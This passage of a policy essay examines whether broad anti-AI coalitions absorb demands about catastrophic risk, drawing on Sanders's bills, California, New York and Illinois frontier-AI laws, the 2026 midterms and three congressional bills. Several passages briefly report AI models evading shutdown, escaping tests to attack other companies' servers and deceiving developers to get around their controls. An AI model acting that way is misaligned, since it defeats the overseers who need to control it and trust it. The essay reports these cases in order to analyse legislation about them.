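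Sun's explanation for the wider anger has clearer implications for whether a broad frame absorbs catastrophic risk. She quotes *The Technology Trap*, in which the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that people judge technologies by what happens to their incomes. Weavers fought the power loom because it did their work, whereas the telescope threatened few people's livelihoods. If Frey is right, a laboratory that keeps a dangerous model for its own researchers might attract very little public anger, because no one has yet lost wages to it.

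Sun thinks the conflict can end peacefully only through some "grand bargain", a major policy that deals with the public's greatest fears about AI and redistributes the gains. She admits she doesn't know what it would contain. Since voters rank extinction so low, a government could strike a popular bargain over jobs, children and electricity prices without including anything on superintelligence. It would then have less reason to address superintelligence later, because most of the angry people would no longer be pressing it to act.

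### Bernie Sanders's separate demands

Sun also observes that politicians now use AI to justify whatever they already wanted. For Sanders, one of her examples, AI is "a shiny new reason" to tax billionaires or introduce single-payer healthcare. Sanders has campaigned against billionaires for decades, so if anti-billionaire politics tends to absorb catastrophic risk, it should have done so in his case.

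In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed stopping the construction of AI data centres. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with findings that list the net worth of five billionaires, beginning with Elon Musk at $826.6 billion. The findings also include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", and they quote a call from Hinton and others to prohibit superintelligence, in almost the same words as the Declaration's clause. But Sanders used that call only as evidence of concern, and the bill contained no such prohibition.

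Under the bill, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed laws that met eight conditions. Seven cover job losses, wealth sharing, electricity bills, the environment, local consent, subsidies and union jobs. The other would require the government to approve AI products before release, to ensure they don't threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Congress could meet this condition without requiring a review of models that companies keep for internal use.

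A moratorium on new data centres would still reduce catastrophic risk somewhat while it lasted, because laboratories need computing power to train larger models. The bill would also block exports of AI hardware to countries without similar laws. But laboratories could keep training models in their existing data centres, and the moratorium would end once Congress passed the other laws and voted to lift it.

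The two sponsors introduced the moratorium differently. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office called it a pause to ensure "the safety of humanity". The June announcement from Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), began with immigration agents using AI for surveillance and people using it to make sexual deepfakes. Supporters who saw only one announcement or the other could easily have different ideas of what the bill was for.

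From that common starting point, Sanders went on to make two more specific demands, one of which is public ownership. In June he introduced a bill for a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, payable in stock. An independent commission would manage the shares in a public fund. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues, much as Ekō does, that AI depends on humanity's collective knowledge and everyone should therefore share the wealth. But he also connects public ownership to the pace of development, saying in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the public must have "the ability to slow it down".

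Public ownership might help, since a commission with half the shares could press a company to delay a risky experiment. According to Newsday, Sanders wants the public to have direct influence over the companies' decisions. But ownership would also give the public a reason to keep the race going. If the public's half of the stock were worth $7 trillion, a pause that reduced the companies' value by 20% would cost the fund $1.4 trillion. The government deciding whether to order the pause would answer to voters who stood to get less from the fund as a result. The fund also wouldn't restrain a foreign laboratory or an American one too small to be taxed. Congress could therefore adopt Sanders's entire ownership plan and leave catastrophic risk unchanged or somewhat worse.

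Sanders's other demand is a ban on artificial superintelligence. On September 3 his office announced a bill to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The target is the same as in his other proposals, but here his complaint is about what the machines could do. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, is the House sponsor.

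The ban would apply to everyone, regardless of who owned the company or how well it treated its workers. Other advanced development would stop until the bill's new federal agency had written safety rules. The agency would also watch for dangerous abilities, such as evading shutdown commands, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The United States would also have to seek international agreements, without which laboratories in other countries could continue their work.

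The bill's definition of superintelligence could cause trouble. Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) describes it as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability. But the summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of domains or tasks. Existing models match people at many mental tasks, so a strict court might find that the ban covered products on sale. The bill's alternative definition is a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is closer to what ControlAI fears, but inspectors would need a way to detect this ability before the system used it.

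Despite these problems, the ban does much better than public ownership on the tests that concern catastrophic risk. People inside the industry also supported it, even though Sanders had attacked oligarchs. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, as did Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Scholz thinks existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

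Sanders is a counterexample to the idea that blaming billionaires makes a campaign forget about extinction. In March he treated a superintelligence ban as something other people had called for, and by September he had a bill devoted to it. Still, one senator can keep a demand separate more easily than a coalition of 300 organisations can. Putting catastrophic risk in its own bill makes it harder to pretend that public ownership has dealt with it, but it also lets a majority that likes the wealth fund pass it without voting for the ban.

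### Choosing whichever message alarms people

Andrew Ng objects on grounds of honesty to groups that test anti-AI messages. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. But when he hears an argument against AI, he considers whether the group making it has a consistent position or is promoting "whatever concerns they think will sway the public".

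Ng compares this to the history of nuclear power. He says that oil companies spent years encouraging exaggerated fears about nuclear plants, that countries then built fewer of them, and that air pollution from other fuels caused millions of early deaths. He takes warfare, job losses and children's welfare seriously, but thinks campaigners exaggerate some of the harm. For instance, he says businesses that overhired during the pandemic now blame AI for layoffs.

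One reply is that members of a coalition can sincerely care about different things. In its statement on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and urges people not to accept that AI adoption is inevitable. American unions were worried about AI's effect on work before Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about jobs. More than two years earlier, in 2023, Hollywood's actors and writers went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on digital replicas and machine-written scripts.

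This defends the unions well, but it works less well for an organiser who fears extinction and talks about jobs because jobs do better in tests. Ng could fairly say that such a person resembles his oil company, since the stated concern is not the main motive. The organiser can answer him by being open about both concerns, as Alfour recommends, but this gives up some of the advantage of leading with jobs.

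People can also be sincere and wrong. In September 2025, hundreds of residents of Howell Township, Michigan, attended a meeting about a proposed data centre, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned its water use. Understanding AI argues that fears about water are greatly exaggerated, because factories and farms use far more, and says that some AI safety advocates agree. These advocates would have to decide whether to campaign with people whose main argument they think is false. They could focus on electricity bills, a better-founded complaint, but they could not stop their allies from talking about water.

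Sincerity doesn't prevent absorption either. A union leader who cares about jobs might trade away a superintelligence clause to protect them. A partner who joined only to please the coalition's funders might insist on the clause for longer.

### The nuclear freeze and the Green New Deal

Robert Benford's 1993 study examines frame disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement, among people who already agreed about the catastrophe. *The Role of Ideas*, a textbook chapter on social movements, describes a dispute of this kind in Austin, Texas. Some groups wanted to campaign on underlying causes, such as the power of the weapons industry, while others wanted to focus on the politicians and policies then driving the arms race. AI campaigners face a similar choice between opposing the power of billionaires and opposing a particular laboratory's plans.

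In a case more directly relevant to absorption, organisers in California drafted a referendum calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons and for moving the money saved to "meet human needs". When polls showed that it would fail, they removed the part about human needs, and voters then passed it. David Snow and Benford used this as an example of overextending a frame, or linking it to too many values. The extra demand was presumably meant to bring in people who cared more about poverty than about missiles, but it seems to have put off more voters than it attracted.

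The California campaign is a limited guide to whether AI campaigners should also drop everything except the catastrophe. Californians in the early 1980s already knew what a nuclear weapon was and had good reason to fear one, so the organisers could cut their bill back to its most familiar part. The most familiar part of an AI bill would probably be the protection of children or jobs, so shortening it in the same way might well remove superintelligence. The California vote was also an expression of opinion, since a state cannot freeze the federal government's weapons, and no company stood to lose billions if it passed.

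Climate campaigners have tried the opposite, adding more demands. The Green New Deal, a congressional resolution that Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2019, combined a rapid move to clean energy with millions of new jobs. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) examined whether such combinations increase public support by testing 40 policies on a representative sample of 2,476 Americans. In its conjoint experiments, people judged hypothetical packages whose contents varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each policy raised or lowered support.

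Adding economic policies, such as a job guarantee or retraining for fossil fuel workers, raised support for a climate package by an average of 12 percentage points, according to the researchers' own account in Common Dreams (2020). Social policies such as affordable housing and a $15 minimum wage added 11 points. Government-run health insurance and free college made the package more popular overall but drove Republicans away, which the economic policies did not do.

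A later experiment found no such benefit. In *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (2024), Marshall, Anderson and colleagues asked 2,521 Americans about four climate policies, each presented alone or paired with one other policy. They measured support on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding economic redistribution or road and bridge repairs made no difference on average. Adding a social justice policy lowered support by 0.05, equivalent to about one person in seven moving from "slightly support" to "slightly oppose". Adding a pause on new environmental regulations, which might have appealed to conservatives, lowered support by 0.08 because liberals disliked it and conservatives were not won over.

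The experiments differ enough that both results could be right. Marshall and colleagues used pairs of policies instead of larger packages, recruited equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, and tested mostly different additions. They explain their result by suggesting that people react more strongly to what they dislike in a package than to what they like. If this applies to AI, a conservative who wants to ban superintelligence might turn against a bill that also taxed billionaires, while a progressive who wanted the tax would support the bill only slightly more.

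These climate results carry over to AI only in part. The experiments measured how many people say they support a package, and a superintelligence ban already had 69% support in the Future of Life Institute's poll. The ban's problem is that few people care enough to vote on it, which neither experiment measured. Participants also saw fixed packages, whereas absorption would happen later, when lawmakers removed the expensive part and kept the popular additions. Even a survey result of 80% support for a bundle could not be used to predict whether lawmakers would keep the ban.

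In a second survey, in May 2020, Bergquist and colleagues asked 1,049 Americans about economic relief during the pandemic. Including investment in wind and solar power raised support by 8.5 points without reducing Republican support. Here climate policy was added to a relief package, rather than the reverse. This suggests a different approach for safety advocates, who could try to add a clause on superintelligence to a bill about jobs or children that was likely to pass anyway. They could do this without leading a coalition, though they would need a sponsor willing to defend the clause.

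### When vagueness helps

A demand can attract support without being precise. The sociologists Francesca Polletta and M. Kai Ho have pointed out that ambiguity can help a movement, because people who would disagree about the details can still act together.

The organisers of Stop the AI Race benefited from a vague demand at their protest in San Francisco on March 21, 2026. Michaël Trazzi, the head organiser, asked companies to commit to pausing if all the others did. He left out how a pause would work, because the details are complicated and would have started arguments. About 200 people came, while earlier protests had drawn closer to 25. Understanding AI calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history. Some of the speakers were more concerned about chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves than about a machine takeover. Rising interest in AI may also have contributed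 to the turnout.

Some evidence also favours being specific. *The Role of Ideas* cites a study in which Daniel Cress and David Snow compared fifteen organisations campaigning for homeless people. They found that a clear and coherent account of the problem and the solution was the most important factor in whether the groups achieved their goals. Blaming "the government" for "homelessness" was too vague, while asking the people who ran shelters to improve conditions gave them a definite task. With only fifteen organisations, other differences could have affected the result, but it makes sense that officials find it easier to grant a request they can understand.

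These findings are compatible if vagueness helps a movement gather a crowd and precision helps it win concessions. Whether a broad frame absorbs catastrophic risk depends on which part of the demand is vague. Everyone at Trazzi's protest could tell that he wanted companies to stop training more powerful AI, even if they had different ideas about how to check that they had. A crowd that has only asked for "AI that serves humanity" has not even agreed on a halt to training, so its leaders could accept a labelling law on its behalf.

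Vagueness also makes it easier for the companies to agree. In January 2026, a few months after Trazzi held a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office, a journalist asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company took part. Hassabis replied, "I think so". The question left open what the pause would forbid, how long it would last and who would check compliance.

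## Which demands have reached elections and legislation

Hassabis could agree to a pause that nobody had described, but legislators have to be more exact because a court must be able to tell whether a company has broken the law. Statutes and bills are therefore the strongest evidence about absorption. If a broad coalition wins and the text contains nothing on catastrophic risk, the coalition has lost that claim, however often its members repeated it.

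### The vote against a moratorium

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas proposed a Senate version that would have let states share in a new broadband fund only if they did not regulate AI. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

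Opponents of the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws had no frame in common. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed removing it, was worried about children and about her state's law against cloning musicians' voices. Forty state attorneys general had written to Congress about scams, deepfakes and other harms to consumers. Seventeen Republican governors objected that the federal government was taking power from the states. Unions wanted states to be able to regulate software that manages workers, and AI safety groups wanted at least one level of government to be free to act on catastrophic risk.

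These groups only had to agree that the moratorium was bad. They would have needed much more agreement to write a law together, because they would have had to settle which companies it covered, what those companies must do and who could punish them. The vote margin also overstates the opposition. Blackburn had negotiated a five-year compromise with Cruz and abandoned it the day before the vote, and Cruz voted to remove the moratorium too once it was clearly going to fail.

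The vote left states free to regulate AI. It did not address catastrophic risk directly, but state laws are the only way American legislators have since done so. Less than three months later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a law on frontier AI that the moratorium would probably have made unenforceable.

### What three states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, to report critical safety incidents within 15 days and to protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison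 Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

California's law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. One of the listed ways this could happen is a model evading its developer's control. The threshold is far below extinction, which gives officials something they can investigate before the worst case.

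Nearly everything these states require fits the accountability frame. Publishing a framework, reporting incidents, admitting auditors and protecting whistleblowers all help outsiders check on a company, and a consumer group could ask for any of them without believing in superintelligence. One duty in SB 53 is harder to explain that way. Large developers must send the state summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments for models they use internally, including models no customer has ever used. They only have to describe the danger, however, and developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt.

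The laws are weaker in the provisions that would constrain companies. Each developer writes its own framework, and a vague framework is hard to violate, so an auditor checking compliance will find little wrong. California counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Agents that escape a test and attack another company's servers might not count, unless they also deceived their developer to get around its controls. New York's fines for a first violation reach $1 million. Anthropic took in that much about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, based on the $16.3 billion total reported in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

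Legislatures in both California and New York passed stronger versions. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and forbidden them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2025, contained a similar prohibition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would remove the prohibition, which they did by amendment in 2026. Both states ended up with laws that name the risk but don't forbid developers to release a model that poses it. The governors blocked the prohibitions under pressure from the industry. Nobody traded them for a clause on jobs or children, so this wasn't absorption, and it could happen to a campaign with no partners at all.

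Demands for child safety have also reached legislation. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue, whereas only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. New York also has a law on companion chatbots. But Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children, and in the same session he vetoed the California Labor Federation's bill on automated discipline.

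The popular causes did not do dramatically better than the unpopular one. California adopted a mild law on chatbots and a mild law on catastrophic risk, refused the stronger version of each, and met none of the unions' demands on discipline. Having a separate bill, SB 53, probably helped catastrophic risk, because legislators couldn't trade that bill against the chatbot rules. Encode, the youth group that Leicht cites as a model of a narrow organisation, was among SB 53's sponsors. Its sponsorship fits Leicht's argument for separate causes quite well, but also means Encode was less narrow than he suggested.

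### What candidates talked about

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, calls AI a newly prominent issue. It lists three concerns that candidates of both parties campaigned on (job losses, electricity bills that voters linked to data centres, and children's use of chatbots) but does not list catastrophic risk.

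An advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, but this was unusual. Hashim and colleagues report that the House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centres in its suggested messages for almost half of the key battleground races, mostly to attack Republicans over $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and governors' races.

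Polls differ on how much AI and data centres mattered to voters, largely because pollsters asked different questions. Fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named them as the most important issue in their vote, but 56% in an NBC exit poll called them a crucial or major factor. Both results could be right if many voters counted AI under living costs. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The exit poll and the advertisements give no reason to think that fear of extinction decided any race.

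### Who won with AI money

Super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $72.3 million into the midterms on AI's account, according to Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*. Groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million of it and the industry's allies $27.9 million. A year earlier the industry had looked far stronger. Its main network, Leading the Future, began with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, but Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. By Gage's count it then lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. (Hashim counts only one of them as competitive.)

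Gage divides the other side into two groups with different frames. The AI safety network, Public First, wants binding rules because advanced AI could be catastrophic. The AI populists object to who controls AI more than to the technology itself, and want to make the industry's money a political liability for candidates who accept it.

The populists appear to have done best, since all eleven of their targets lost. That total counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because two groups targeted him, so ten people lost, nine of them Republicans. Public First backed candidates of both parties. Of the nine that Gage names, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53.

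Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so even if this money had changed no votes, most of the Democrats whom Public First backed would still have won, and most of the Republicans it backed would still have lost. Nearly all of the populists' targets would also have lost, and Gage makes the same point about them. The wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat whom the populists opposed, but a single race is weak evidence that the money mattered.

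The names of the safety network's committees are perhaps more informative than its record. It supports Democrats through a committee called Jobs and Democracy and Republicans through one called Defending Our Values. Its donors worry about catastrophe, but they evidently judged that voters should hear about something else first. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the network, so a frontier lab also paid for much of what the press called a victory for AI safety. That money may make it harder for some of the winning candidates to support rules that Anthropic opposes, though nobody has shown that it does.

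### A mandate about data centres

Voters were clearest about data centres. Forty of 41 local ballot measures went against them, and in Texas Gina Hinojosa unseated the governor, Greg Abbott, after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity. A delay of that size could slow the training of larger models, which makes these results more significant than the scattered local victories of 2025. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, is sceptical. According to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), he pointed out that laboratories can build in other states or countries, and that years of anger about social media produced no meaningful regulation from Congress.

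The new majority hasn't agreed on what it was elected to do. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes a party insider as saying, "There is no plan," and describes several camps. Progressives around Bernie Sanders want moratoriums and protection for workers. Another group would start with measures most people accept, such as making California's and New York's disclosure rules national and limiting features that addict children. Others have taken up the safety lobby's demands, including independent audits and limits on chip exports.

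The camp that wants to start with easy measures is the most likely to drop catastrophic risk, yet even its package would include the disclosure rules, which exist because of that risk. This counts against the view that absorption would be total. Three states had already made a limited version of the safety demand ordinary enough for cautious politicians to propose.

### Three bills in Congress

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. By December, none of the three major proposals under consideration would override stronger state laws, so the position of the July 2025 coalition had in effect prevailed a second time.

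*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

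The table sorts their main clauses by the argument each depends on. A clause goes under catastrophic risk alone if someone who expected no catastrophe would have little reason to ask for it.

| Clause | Where it appears | Argument it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of advanced models | All three | Accountability |
| Government power to block a dangerous model | All three | Accountability |
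| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Accountability |
| Liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | SAFE AI Act | Accountability |
| Testing before a company uses a model internally | SAFE AI Act | Accountability, since July 2026 |
| Required levels of meaningful human oversight | SAFE AI Act | Human control |
| Limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development | SAFE AI Act | Catastrophic risk alone |

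A year earlier, the clause on internal testing would have belonged in the last category. The attack on Hugging Face then gave anyone who runs a server a reason to want such tests, so the argument for the clause changed without anyone redesigning a frame.

Most of the clauses in the table concern accountability. In these bills, that means proving safety in advance, so the clauses largely avoid the problem of companies being unable to pay for a catastrophe. The limit on growth differs because it could restrain a laboratory whose models had passed every test so far. Hashim and colleagues think that this limit and the oversight clause would together let officials ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. The limit on growth is the clause closest to what ControlAI wants, though none of the three bills bans superintelligence, as Sanders proposes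 to do.

It is also the clause that the fewest groups have reason to defend. A union might welcome slower progress for its members' sake, but parents and consumer groups would lose nothing they had asked for if negotiators cut the clause.

### How the sponsors described their bills

The lawmakers behind the strongest bill used the least alarming language. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself" and complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Maloy, the Republican, wants developers to show they have "done their homework" and is pleased that Utah could keep its own safeguards. Beyer refers to recent incidents and expert warnings, but none of the three mentions extinction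 or superintelligence.

Schiff was blunter in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), a September essay. He writes of an "existential threat to humankind" and of developers losing control of rogue agents, then turns to Congress's failure to regulate social media. Obernolte also promised to protect Americans "from catastrophic risk" when he introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His bill relied mainly on disclosure, audits and incident reports, and it would have replaced a patchwork of state standards with uniform national ones.

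Three bills are too few to establish a pattern, but a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress is consistent with them and deals almost entirely with catastrophe. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The wording follows California's, but California uses its definition to decide what companies must disclose, while Anthropic's draft would limit which models the government could block.

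Because the draft requires a danger to be "imminent", an official who believed that a model might escape control in a year, after further training, would have no grounds to act. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Anthropic defends its proposals as sensible policies that Congress should adopt. Either way, a bill can define catastrophic risk precisely and use that definition to prevent regulators from intervening.

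In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a coalition letter to the Senate's leaders that is a better example of naming the risk. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies signed it alongside the Future of Life Institute and other safety groups. The signatories wrote that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for mandatory government standards and for independent examination of models before companies deploy them, even internally. Near the end, they listed extra rules on children's chatbots among other measures that deserve attention.

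This is the opposite of what Leicht predicts. Consumer and family advocacy groups signed a letter that put catastrophic risk first and one of their own causes second. But signing a letter takes little effort, and this one was about frontier AI from the start. A harder test would come if Senate leaders offered Common Sense Media a strong children's bill and nothing else.

### Frames, events and an eighteen-month wait

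This record does not show how much the frames contributed. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected no movement on Kennedy's bill, Sanders's ban or a safety bill from the Republican Josh Hawley. Human control and accountability were already respectable slogans by then. The main change over the following weeks was in who would run Congress. The attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation had come shortly before, and tens of millions of dollars went into the campaign. Sponsors may also choose their remedy first and then look for words that will sell it. If so, the accountability language in the SAFE AI Act is evidence of the audience its sponsors had in mind, but little evidence of why they wrote the clause on growth.

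Party control also matters for what happens next. Hashim expects a strong frontier AI bill to pass early in 2027, and thinks Donald Trump might sign it because the election hurt him and the companies are softening their opposition. But the SAFE AI Act's clause on growth allows officials to impose limits without requiring them to, so an administration that thought the danger was exaggerated could sign the act, hire the evaluators and never impose a limit.

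Most of the Act's measures would also take 18 months to start, although the Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. According to Irwin and colleagues, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If that pace held, 18 months would bring as much progress on such tasks as three years at the earlier rate. If the bill passed early in 2027, officials could limit the growth of AI capabilities from the second half of 2028.
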